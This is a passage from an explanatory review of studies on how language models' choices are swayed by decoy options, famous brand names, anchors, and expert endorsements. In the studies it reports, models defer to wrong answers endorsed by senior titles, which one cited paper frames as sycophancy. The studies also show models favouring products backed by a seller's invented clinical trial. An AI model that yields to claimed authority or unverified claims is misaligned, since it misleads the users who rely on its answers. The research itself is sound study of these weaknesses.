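| Flan-T5 | instruction-tuned | −18 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | text prediction only | 3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 24 | −3 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces such biases or amplifies them. For the decoy effect, the table supports this only in part. DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Across all orders, the target is last in half of the two-option lists and a third of the three-option lists, so a model that always picks the last option scores −17, as does one that picks at random. The rise from −17 for DaVinci to 8 for DaVinci-003 is therefore partly because DaVinci-003 had begun to respond to what the options were, which a model must do before a decoy can sway it.

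Flan-T5's −18 has a different cause. Without a decoy, the model already chose the expensive target nearly every time, so the target's share could hardly rise. When an even more expensive decoy was added, the model sometimes chose the decoy although it was no better than the target, which is a worse mistake than the decoy effect.

The Mistral pair is the cleanest comparison, because Mistral 7B Instruct differs from Mistral 7B only in its instruction tuning. With tuning, the score rose from 3 to 24 for expensive targets and did not change significantly for cheaper ones. So tuning can produce a decoy effect, but it did not do so consistently. The other two biases in the study increased more regularly with tuning, including the certainty effect, an excessive preference for a sure gain over a risky one.

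GPT-4 had the largest decoy effect, at 38 pp for expensive targets and 5 pp for cheaper ones. Its prompts included one unrelated example of a choice, because GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose without it. OpenAI had not released the version without tuning, so we can't tell from this result whether tuning caused the effect. The researchers suggest that similar questions and answers in the tuning data may be responsible, but they did not examine that data.

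### A weaker candidate for the job

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, replaced the products with job applicants. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair recruiter and hire one person for a job with two equally important qualifications. For a nursing job, the target had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care. The competitor had six and three, and the decoy had two and five. The decoy was therefore worse than the target on both qualifications, but better than the competitor on patient care.

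The models had to answer with a single letter. Because both models were strongly biased toward certain positions and letters, the researchers tested all six orders of the candidates. They calculated GPT-3.5's choice rates from its token probabilities and sampled 100 answers per order from GPT-4.

The decoy raised the target's share for all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4, though the average effect was larger with GPT-4. When the nurses were listed in one particular order, adding the decoy took GPT-4 from almost never hiring the target to almost always hiring it. That jump overstates the decoy's influence, because putting a decoy at the top of the list also changes the other two candidates' positions and letters. Averaging over the six orders reduces this problem.

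The exception for GPT-4 was the mechanical engineer, where the decoy had no significant effect. The target had a PhD and three years of experience with design software, the competitor a bachelor's degree and six years, and the decoy a master's degree and two years. When the researchers changed the decoy's degree to a PhD, the target's share rose significantly. The decoy effect can evidently occur for this occupation too, although a researcher who tries many decoys will find some that work by chance.

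That result came from a larger exercise in which Valkanova and Yordanov gave the third candidate every combination of qualifications and mapped the outcome. The patterns were orderly:

- A candidate whom only the target dominated helped the target, and one whom only the competitor dominated helped the competitor.
- A candidate who was worse than both made little difference.
- With years of experience, the effect was strongest when the third candidate was strictly worse than the target on both. With degrees, it was strongest when the two had the same degree.

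GPT-3.5 responded to decoys in a fairly small area of the map. GPT-4 responded over a wider area and more unevenly.

The map also covered *phantom decoys*, which are better than the target but unavailable. In this case, the better candidate lacked the work permit that the job required. In people, a phantom can increase the target's appeal. The two models showed the same tendency, but less consistently than with ordinary decoys.

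Another experiment varied the candidates' gender through the words "his" and "her". With GPT-3.5, a decoy of the target's own gender was significantly more effective than one of the other gender, for both male and female targets. In two occupations, a male decoy made the female target less likely to be chosen, although she was better qualified than he was. GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average. Its response varied between jobs, but the experiment covered only six, too few to explain the variation. An employer who saw only the hiring decisions could mistake this effect of the decoy's gender for a general preference for men or for women.

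An applicant could exploit the effect by sending a second, slightly weaker CV under another name. It can also arise by accident, for example when a database holds both an old and a current version of someone's CV.

### Could the shift be reasonable?

A shopper who doesn't know what kettles cost can learn about prices and scores from the third one. If another maker charges $65 for a score of 85, then $60 for 90 looks like a good price and 70 looks like a low score, so moving towards B could be sensible. The researchers invented the decoy in these experiments, but the model has no access to that information.

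This explanation is plausible for the product questions, because they give quality ratings without indicating what counts as high. It is less plausible for the hiring questions, which state that the two qualifications matter equally, and years of experience can be understood without a scale. GPT-3.5's response to gender is also hard to explain this way, since a weaker applicant provides the same information about the applicant pool whether the prompt calls the applicant "he" or "she". A direct test would tell the model beforehand the normal range of prices and quality, or tell it that the third option was randomly generated, but neither experiment did this.

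It is harder to rule out that familiarity with the decoy effect influenced the models' choices. The effect appears in textbooks and marketing advice, so it was almost certainly in their training data. The models are unlikely to have memorised answers to these particular questions, because both teams generated new combinations of numbers. But a model may recognise the pattern of two balanced options and a slightly worse copy of one of them. It could then imitate the people in the textbook examples or avoid their mistake. Changing the numbers does not remove the pattern, so a test that hides it in long product pages would be more informative.

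The effect in people also depends on the details of the experiment. Valkanova and Yordanov cite research that found a badly placed decoy can have no effect or even help the competitor. Two groups reported failed replications in 2014, and Huber and colleagues replied that the effect returns when experiments keep the main features of the original design. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, describe the effect as robust when people weigh up values. Results have been inconsistent for judgments about what people see, and some studies have found the reverse effect.

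A null result from one decoy, like the one for the mechanical engineer, is therefore weak evidence of immunity. An effect from a carefully placed decoy also doesn't show that the products in an ordinary shop will produce one. Hoshino (2024) points out that researchers have rarely tested the effect in real purchases, where people spend their own money and products aren't described by a simple pair of numbers. Both of the main experiments on models used such pairs.

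### Tests from 2024 to 2026

There is very little evidence about current models. The two detailed experiments used models that are now at least three years old, and the main tests from 2026 either add a third option that is not a true decoy or add no third option.

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, compared how people and models rate the credibility of medical information. Both showed a decoy effect, but models showed it in more conditions. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found the decoy effect in several GPT models, along with the opposite effect, *repulsion*, in which the decoy helps the competitor. The conditions that produced each effect differed somewhat from those in people. The other options still affected the models' responses when the researchers asked for suggestions or a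 list of pros and cons, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

The evidence for agents that operate a graphical interface, by reading the screen and clicking, is a 2025 paper by Kevin Bösch on the decoy effect in "computer control agents". *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, including Bösch, 2026) summarises that paper as showing that the effect carries over to such agents, but its own experiment used no decoys. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), the agents were simulated drivers that reasoned in words about which road to take. When an inferior road was added, few of them took it, but its presence shifted traffic towards the road that dominated it.

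The broadest recent test of independence is in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which covers 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model chose between two investment portfolios with different returns and risks, and then again after the researchers had added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. Because both original portfolios dominate the third, it gives no reason to favour one of them. If adding it multiplies or divides the odds between the original two by a factor r, counted so that r is at least 1, the independence score is

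I = 2 / (1 + r).

A score of 1 means no change in the odds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.50, which corresponds to a threefold change. Llama 3.1 8B did best, at 0.92, and Gemma 4 31B did worst, at 0.12, which corresponds to a change of about 15-fold.

These factors can be large even when the model's choices barely change. Raising a probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example, increases the odds about tenfold but hardly affects what the model chooses. The models' rankings were mostly stable, and the researchers expect the instability to affect choices only when a model is nearly indifferent. The score also ignores the direction of the change, so it can't show whether a third option helps the one it most resembles.

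Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured the direction of the decoy effect. They tested Jev, a commercial decision model that gives each option a probability, on sorting tasks such as matching a bank customer's message to one of 77 topics. For each message, they offered the correct topic and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third option.

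Every kind of addition changed the odds more than repeating the same call did, even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. The odds typically changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. A third topic similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which raised the odds of the correct one by about 10%. This is the similarity pattern that the decoy effect contradicts. It does not show that Jev is immune to decoys, because one topic can resemble another without being worse in every respect.

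One part of this study also shows why a violation of independence isn't always an error. The researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. If independence held, the paraphrase would draw as much support as the original, and the correct answer's probability would drop from 66% to about 49% merely because the wrong answer appeared twice. It dropped to 64%, which is much more sensible. A rise in the target's share after a worse option is added can't be justified this way, so regularity is the better test for a buyer.

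Every question in the September 2026 study by Sun and colleagues had only two options, so the study did not test decoys. Its results on treats and practical purchases are still relevant because they show how other context affects newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to this context; Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. Turning on reasoning in four Qwen 3 models did not reduce the effect and significantly increased it in two of them.

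The context mattered most when the model had no clear preference without it. Changing the eight questions before the test, all about other products, from practical purchases to treats also raised the share of premium choices from 49% to 74%. Decoys may likewise matter most between closely matched products, as order does, but this is a guess by analogy, and not all influences work the same way. In the shopping experiment by Halimeh and colleagues, more reasoning made agents less likely to accept a preselected product but more likely to follow what other customers had bought.

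### Warnings, separate scores and filters

Valkanova and Yordanov tried to reduce the effect by adding a long warning to the prompt. It explained ordinary and phantom decoys, worked through an example, and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore dominated ones. On average, the warning did not significantly change the effect in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, and slightly increased it for other jobs. The test covered only six occupations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Rewriting the recruiter's description in four ways, some of which stressed impartiality, did not reliably help either.

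Itzhak and colleagues put up to five examples of unrelated choices in the prompt, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, so that the model could learn the format. As they added examples, the decoy effect decreased steadily in Mistral 7B Instruct but showed no clear trend in DaVinci-003.

A more thorough remedy is to ask about each option separately. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes/no question about each topic and took the topic with the highest probability of "yes". Adding topics then had almost no effect on the scores of the others. But Jev picked the right topic 8.7 percentage points less often than when it saw the whole list, and with 128 topics its accuracy was 69% instead of 85%. Separate questions remove the harmful comparisons between options, but also the ones that help a model choose well.

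Running each pair of options in a separate prompt would avoid the decoy effect, since a model that sees only A and B can't respond to a decoy. But it would take many comparisons. Eight products would need 28, or 56 with each pair in both orders. Valkanova and Yordanov tested pairwise comparison only as advice within a single prompt, which is much weaker than running each pair separately.

When the attributes are numbers, ordinary software could instead delete every dominated option before the model sees the list. This would take little computation and remove the $65 kettle without affecting A or B. But the comparison would have to include every attribute that matters, because a kettle that is worse on price and quality might be the only one that fits the kitchen. The software would also keep third options that are extreme but not dominated. When the extra candidate had one year of experience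 in one skill and eight in the other, GPT-4 chose the target more often, apparently because the target had become the compromise between two extremes.

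## A famous brand against nine invented ones: the effect of prior knowledge

The prior effect comes from associations a model learned in training, such as what Duracell sells and what buyers think of it. Because of these associations, a brand name can change the model's choice even if the prompt says nothing else about the brand. A decoy, by contrast, changes the choice through something in the prompt. If two packs of batteries have the same price, rating and specifications and a model keeps choosing the Duracell pack wherever it appears in the list, the prior effect is the likely reason.

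### Starting points set within the prompt

A prompt can also contain a number that pulls the answer towards it, such as a crossed-out "was $200" beside a price of $120. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. An experimenter can measure it by changing the number and seeing how far the answer moves. Associations from training are harder to edit, so experiments on brands change the name instead.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models 50 factual questions with numerical answers. The prompt first mentioned a number, either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5, and described it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. The anchoring index compares the gap between the model's two estimates with the gap between the two anchors:

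index = (ln estimate after high anchor − ln estimate after low anchor) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor).

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 0.946. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so this model's estimates typically differed by a factor of about 2.15 because of a number that should not have affected them. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, which means its estimates differed by about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small averages.

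A low index may only mean that the model could already answer the question correctly. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped the anchoring tests planned for it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that anchors can fail to shift a model's answers when its confidence is high, even if those answers are wrong, but do shift them when its confidence is low, even if the model is usually accurate. Order effects are also largest when the model's confidence is low.

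Anchors may therefore matter more in judgement calls, which have no answer to remember. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on business decisions designed to provoke six human biases. Only anchoring moved the models in the same direction as people, and longer reasoning did not reduce it. This result comes from only five anchoring scenarios. But *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations.

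The result can also depend on the details of the test. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment, varying factors such as the model, the question and the distance of the anchor. In some versions the estimates moved away from the anchor, and in others they moved towards it more than people's estimates usually do.

### One known name among ten

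In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested the effect of prior knowledge by asking models to recommend one of ten skincare products for a 25-year-old programmer with oily, acne-prone skin. One product was from a real brand, such as CeraVe or Paula's Choice, and the other nine were from invented brands with names like AquaVita Rejuvenate. Chu and Hou dropped any invented name that had more than 100 Google results or that a model linked to a specific product. All ten products had the same active ingredient, price, rating (4.5 stars) and number of reviews (5,000).

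GPT-4o-mini (an old, small model), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, across four kinds of product and in both English and Chinese. If they had no preference between names, they would have recommended it about 67 times. The products' brief, neutral descriptions were not identical, but small differences in wording are very unlikely to explain such a uniform result.

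Skincare is hard to judge before buying, so shoppers have more reason than usual to rely on a brand name. Chu and Hou repeated the test with USB-C cables and AA batteries, whose specifications are easier to compare. Anker and Duracell still won every valid trial.

The preference for the real brand almost disappeared when the invented brand was clearly better. In head-to-head comparisons, the researchers gave each brand either good or bad specifications. The real brand won about 97% of the time when both were good or both were bad. When the invented brand had good specifications and the real brand had bad ones, the real brand won 3.0% of the time, with a range of 1.7% to 4.6% depending on the kind of product.

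### How large an advantage it takes

To find how much better the invented brand had to be to win, Chu and Hou started with identical products and improved one specification of the invented brand in four steps. The table shows how often the invented brand won.

| Improved specification | Identical products | Smallest advantage | Highest rate at any step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | 6.0% | 64.3% | 76.7% |
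| Price | 3.6% | 66.8% | 81.5% |
| Number of reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% | 89.8% |
| Ingredients | 4.2% | 77.3% | 86.3% |

Most of the change comes with the smallest advantage, which for ratings was 0.1 stars. The researchers estimate the break-even point, at which each brand wins half the time, by drawing a straight line between the first two results:

0.1 × (50 − 6.0) / (64.3 − 6.0) = 0.075 stars.

The same calculation puts the break-even point at a 7.3% lower price or 1.6 times as many reviews. The experiment did not include an advantage of 0.075 stars, and the relationship may not be linear, so the safer conclusion is that the break-even point for the three models together is below 0.1 stars.

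The average of 0.075 stars combines two models that switch to the invented brand at a very small rating advantage with one that mostly doesn't switch. When the invented brand's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude 22%. In English alone, Claude chose it only 11% of the time. With larger rating advantages, Claude's figure rose to about 42.5% and levelled off, so Claude had no break-even rating within the range tested.

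Claude usually switched when the invented brand was clearly better. A real brand won with worse specifications in 21 choices, and even if Claude made all of them, it did so only about 9% of the time. Its reluctance to switch for a higher rating alone could mean that it overvalues the famous name or that it puts less trust in ratings, and this experiment can't separate the two.

### Why the brand always wins and explains 1.2%

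Chu and Hou also had the models rank lists of ten products, and calculated how much of the variation in rank went with each factor. Product specifications accounted for 82.4%, position in the list for 6.5% and brand for 1.2%. This looks hard to square with 670 wins out of 670. The average ranks, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, show how both can be true:

| Specifications | Real brand | Invented brand |
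| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

A product with high specifications comes first whatever its name, and one with low specifications comes last or nearly last. The name makes a large difference only in the middle row, where it shifts the product by about four places. The 1.2% averages the effect of the name over all three rows, including the two in which it could hardly matter, whereas the 670 trials tested only tied products. Variance is also calculated from squared distances, so the eight or nine places between high and low specifications count for far more than the four places from the name.

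The percentage explained by brand also depends on the mix of products. The published figures are consistent with a data set in which about one ranked product in ten carried the real name. With equal numbers of real and invented names, the same average ranks would produce a figure of about 3%. If all the products had been of medium quality, brand would have explained much more.

So neither figure measures how much brands matter in an actual shop, which depends on how often products are close to a tie. Chu and Hou point out that competing skincare products often have nearly the same active ingredients at similar concentrations. But products on a real page rarely have the same price, rating and number of reviews, and a new brand usually starts with far fewer reviews than CeraVe. The experiment gave the invented brands 5,000 reviews each, which removed one of the main disadvantages of being new.

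### Invented clinical evidence

If any sign of quality can break a tie, a seller may be able to break it with a made-up one. In their second experiment, Chu and Hou kept the specifications identical and added a sales claim to the invented brand's description. One claim was that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants, which did not exist, had shown it to work. The invented brand won about 4% of the time without a claim, and the table shows how often it won with one.

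| Type of claim | All three models | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical evidence and experts | 73.3% | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Popularity with other users | 50.7% | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Comparison with pricier products | 12.9% | 0% | 34% | 3% |
| Scarcity | 11.6% | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Harm from not using such a product | 9.6% | 0% | 25% | 2% |

Sales pressure, such as a warning that small batches sell out within days, had little effect on the models' choices, but claims that resembled evidence had a strong effect. This is an authority effect, which expert names can also cause on factual questions. Claude was again the least affected, but it chose the invented brand more often when a made-up trial supported it (55%) than when the brand had a higher rating (about 42.5% at most).

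Stronger claims did not always work better. When the description cited a Stanford laboratory, a journal, an award and recommendations from 97% of dermatologists, the invented brand's win rate rose to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 100% with Gemini, but fell to 8.8% with Claude. Combining the trial with claims of popularity also reduced the brand's win rate with Claude, from 55% to 21.2%. Claude may be less likely to choose a brand whose description is implausibly good, although three levels of intensity are too few to establish a pattern.

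The researchers matched the clinical claim's win rate to the rating advantage that had produced the same rate, and found the claim equivalent to 0.17 stars, or a 15.3% discount. The 0.17 is less precise than it looks, because win rates barely rose once the rating advantage passed 0.1 stars. The 95% interval for the claim's win rate is 58.9% to 86.7%. The lower end corresponds to about 0.09 stars, but no rating advantage produced a win rate as high as the upper end. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures a cue's value directly, as the price premium that cancels its effect.

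The models could not check the seller's claim of a trial with 120 participants. A real trial of that size would be a good reason to prefer one of two otherwise identical creams, but a seller's unsupported mention of one is much weaker evidence. The mistake is treating the two alike, and a shopping service could avoid it by verifying such claims before the model reads them.

### When every rival makes the same claim

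The third experiment again used ten products, with the clinical claim attached to none, one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands. The real brand always kept its neutral description. The first four columns of figures show how often the models recommended the real brand, and the last shows the average share of recommendations for each brand with the claim.

| Brands making the claim | All three models | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | Share per claimant |
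| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 71.9% | 21.9% | 71.9% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 89.4% | 46.9% | 91.2% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 99.4% | 96.2% | 84.9% | 0.7% |

When one invented brand claimed clinical evidence, it took most of the famous brand's recommendations. But as more invented brands made the claim, the famous brand regained them, and when all nine made it, the famous brand got 93.8%. The logit choice rule predicts that its share should fall with each added claimant. One claimant beats the famous brand by about 4.05 to 1, so nine should leave it with 1 / (1 + 9 × 4.05), or 2.7%. The models evidently responded to a claim that set one product apart and went back to the known name when the claim no longer did so, rather than adding a fixed bonus for clinical evidence.

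This may be partly reasonable, since a clinical trial cited for one product is informative, but nine products citing the same number of participants and the same statistical result look like copied advertising. The researchers list only one wording for the claim at this strength, so the recovery may depend partly on the repetition. Real sellers would write different claims, so the famous brand might recover less against them.

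Chu and Hou describe the incentives as similar to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by an action that leaves everyone worse off when all take it. The invented brands did have a reason to make the claim, since those without it received none of the 1,414 recommendations in trials where only some made it. But they were not clearly worse off when all nine made it. Each then got 0.7% of recommendations, compared with nothing when none made the claim, so they would be worse off only if the claim cost more to make than that small share is worth. The first brand to make the claim does clearly lose when all the others copy it, because its share falls from 80.2% to 0.7%.

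All these results depend on the model seeing the famous brand. Its reputation with the model doesn't help if an earlier step filters the brand out. In a small additional test, software first selected the five products whose descriptions best matched the request. When no brand made the claim, the famous brand was never among the five, so the models never recommended it. When the software passed all ten products to the models, the earlier results returned. Commercial search systems are much more elaborate than the software in this test.

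### Two audits that seem to disagree

Experiments with invented brands show that a brand's name can affect a model's choice. In an *audit*, researchers instead ask models ordinary shopping questions and record which brands the models name. Two audits from autumn 2026 reached different conclusions about whether models favour popular brands.

*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) found that brands in the most popular fifth appeared in language models' answers 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the model. Popularity and mentions were positively correlated in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, sector and search setting. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers out of 100, whether or not the model could search the web.

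*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found very limited evidence of popularity bias. L.L.Bean jackets, Black+Decker drills and Braun coffee makers never appeared in the answers to simple requests. Disney Cruise Line hardly ever appeared, while the less famous Viking was prominent. For drills and jackets, the models tended to recommend premium brands over mass-market ones.

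The audits differed in nearly every part of their design:

| | Monaco and colleagues | Malthouse and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 80 questions in Italian about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport | "I am looking for a…" drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or cruise |
| Models | Three, with and without web search | Six, without web search |
| Answers | 19,200 | 1,200 |
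| Brands included | 1,176 that at least one model mentioned five times or more | Leading brands from market data, plus others that models named in trial runs |
| Measure of popularity | Google searches for the brand name | A consumer survey measure of how prominent the brand is in people's minds |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the audits measure popularity. Malthouse and colleagues also had data on Google searches for each brand together with its product category. These searches were the strongest predictor of how prominently a brand appeared, ahead of online discussion, news coverage, advertising and Wikipedia views. Both audits therefore find that more popular brands do better when popularity is measured by Google searches. The survey measure also covers only leading brands, and an effect of fame is harder to detect among brands that are all famous. The researchers judged the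 survey measure's influence from graphs and left it out of their statistical model.

The way each study chose its brands also affects its results. Monaco and colleagues included only brands that appeared in the models' answers, so they could not detect famous brands that the models never mention. Malthouse and colleagues could, and their most useful finding is that the models never mention some household names. But they also added some brands because the models had recommended them in trial runs. This brings in less famous brands that do well, which makes the link between fame and recommendations look weaker.

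Neither audit can show that the name causes the recommendation, since popular brands may also make better products. Monaco and colleagues tested the effect of the name by giving four models five real product pages to rank, then changing only the brand and product names on one page. That page's average rank was 3.21 under its real names and 3.65 under invented ones, or 0.44 places lower (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). Moving the page from the top of the input list to the bottom lowered its rank by 0.27 places.

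That effect is much smaller than 670 wins out of 670, but here the five pages described different products, so the models could compare much more than the names. This supports the view that a brand works mainly as a tiebreaker.

The name swap also separates the effect of being known from the effect of being popular. With the same invented product name, a less popular real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented brand, and a more popular real brand ranked another 0.05 places higher (interval −0.11 to 0.22). The experiment therefore showed a clear disadvantage to being unknown but no clear benefit from extra popularity, though it could have missed a moderate one. Chu and Hou had argued that their result reflects a preference for the famous brand and not a distrust of unfamiliar names, because a small advantage was enough to overcome the effect. But a mild distrust would be just as easy to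 overcome, and the name swap makes that explanation more plausible.

Rewriting the page to be clearer, more fluent or more authoritative, without changing any facts, moved it up only 0.02 places. So the invented trial in the skincare experiment probably worked because it added an apparent fact, not because it sounded confident.

Both teams found that describing the shopper's needs changes which brands appear. Craftsman drills never appeared in answers to the simple request, but they appeared in 35.4% when the prompt described a particular buyer and use. L.L.Bean jackets rose from zero to only 5.4%. In the Italian audit, adding a short description of the buyer weakened the link between popularity and mentions. A user who wants more than the default brands can therefore find some others by saying what the product is for.

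### When a brand is a reason to buy

A product page may not say how long a battery lasts after a year in a drawer or whether a cream irritates the skin. A brand can be evidence about these things, because an established maker has a record, and often has better quality control and more to lose from a bad product. The model may also know something about the real product that the prompt doesn't mention. Products with "identical specifications" in the experiments match on the listed attributes, but their quality may still differ.

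As with a "best seller" badge, even slight evidence is enough to settle a tie, so the famous brand's 670 wins don't prove that the model made an error. Whether its preference is a mistake depends on how much worse an option it will accept to get the famous brand.

Suppose a cream from an unknown maker has a 5% chance of causing a rash, a cream from a known maker has a 1% chance, and a rash costs the buyer the equivalent of $50. The known name is then worth 4% of $50, or $2, which is 13% of the price of a $15 cream. A model that switches brands for a 7.3% discount gives the name too little weight. If the difference in risk is only one percentage point, the name is worth 50 cents, or about 3% of the price, and the same model gives it too much weight. Nobody has measured the difference for the products in these experiments, so the break-even points can't show whether the models rely on brands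 too much.

Independent laboratory tests could show whether famous brands are better than obscure ones with similar prices, ratings and review counts, and by how much. If the famous brands are no better, a model is wrong to pay extra for them. Fame comes from advertising as well as quality. A model's knowledge of a brand also ends with its training data, so the model may keep favoring a once-good brand after its products have become worse.

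An easier test is to give the model the information about quality that the brand is supposed to convey. The prompt could state that both creams come from the same factory and batch, and differ only in the label. A preference based on product quality should then disappear. If the model still pays more for CeraVe, it is paying for the name itself, which makes sense only if the shopper wants the name. Neither Chu and Hou nor Monaco and colleagues tried this.

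Researchers could also test real brands with a poor record. A model that relies on learned information about quality should rank a notorious brand below an unknown one, while a model that only favours familiar names would do the reverse. The name swap can't distinguish the two, because all its real brands had already appeared in the models' answers to requests for recommendations.

Monaco and colleagues suggest testing real brands founded after a model's training ended, with web search switched on. These brands would be absent from the training data, but the model could find independent reviews of them. If it found good reviews of a new brand and still favoured equally good older ones, it would be penalising the brand for being new.

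## Wrong answers endorsed by experts: the authority effect

In the skincare experiment, an invented clinical trial led models to choose an unknown brand over a famous one. Endorsements can also change a model's answer to an exam or trivia question. These questions have right answers, so researchers can tell when an endorsement made the model's answer worse. It is harder to say when the model should not have followed the endorsement, because deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible.

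### When to defer

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A model assigns a probability of 90% to one, and an endorser backs the other. The endorser is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's. Since they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that the model is right and the endorser wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that the model's answer is correct is therefore 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the endorser is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, and the model should switch.

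If the model is right with probability p and the endorser with probability r, then after a disagreement

P(model is right) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r].

This drops below 50% when r is greater than p, so with two options the model should go with whichever is more reliable, its own answer or the endorser's. A model is biased when it defers more than the endorser's reliability and its own evidence support. It can also defer too little.

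Many experiments use only wrong endorsements, so any deference counts as a fault and a model that ignores every endorsement gets the best possible score.

### From first-year student to physician

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 open models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, one in mathematics, one in law and two in medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight times with an added line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." Each field had endorsers at four levels of expertise, which in medicine were a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician. Each endorsed the right answer once and a wrong answer once, without giving reasons, so only the title differed between levels.

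The table shows how wrong endorsements changed accuracy in five cases, in percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 is a small version with eight billion parameters.

| Model and subject | Accuracy alone | Lowest level | Second | Third | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, medicine | 54.3% | −1.9 | −3.3 | −9.3 | −35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 62.3% | +2.4 | −0.6 | −3.8 | −22.5 |
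| Qwen 2.5 14B, medicine | 52.3% | +18.1 | +15.2 | +9.4 | −6.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, law | 46.0% | −14.7 | −25.4 | −21.5 | −39.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 27.6% | −20.9 | −15.7 | −22.8 | −22.8 |

In medicine and law, the most senior expert misled the models by far the most. In mathematics, a high-school student misled DeepSeek-R1 almost as much as a professor did. On its own, that model got only 27.6% of the five-option questions right, when guessing would get 20%, so it had little basis for favoring its own answers over anyone else's.

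In the Qwen row, accuracy rose by 18.1 percentage points even when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 6.2 points when the student endorsed the right one. The extra line seems to have helped regardless of its content, perhaps by making the model more likely to respond with a letter. For this model, it is therefore safer to compare the authority levels with each other than with the baseline.

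Wrong endorsements from top experts can also make a model more confident. Mammen and colleagues measured this with *entropy*, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1's average entropy fell by 0.261, even though its accuracy dropped to 18.7%. When any of the three less senior endorsers did so, entropy rose by 0.11 to 0.13.

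Does this show too much deference? When the physician endorsed the right answer, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose by 38.1 points, to 92.4%. If physicians are right a share r of the time, the model's accuracy with their help is

92.4% × r + 18.7% × (1 − r).

This equals the model's unaided 54.3% when r is 48%. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, accuracy would be 85%. Listening to a physician is therefore a good policy overall for a model that gets nearly half the exam wrong. Switching would still be a mistake on questions where the model had strong grounds for its own answer, and these averages don't show how often that happened.

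The clearest error occurred at the low end of the expertise scale. When a first-year medical student endorsed the right answer, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 12.7 points. The model apparently counted the student's endorsement as evidence against an answer, although a medical student surely does better than chance.

### Titles, claims and sources

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, found a similar pattern later in the year. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* tested three small models on medical questions, and a physician's wrong hint again misled them the most and a first-year student's the least.

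*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) concluded instead that models agree with wrong opinions regardless of the user's claimed expertise. Joswin and colleagues attribute the difference to study design. In the 2025 study, users described their own skill in the first person, without a recognised title, and often in a field unrelated to the question. Such claims deserve less weight because any user can make them.

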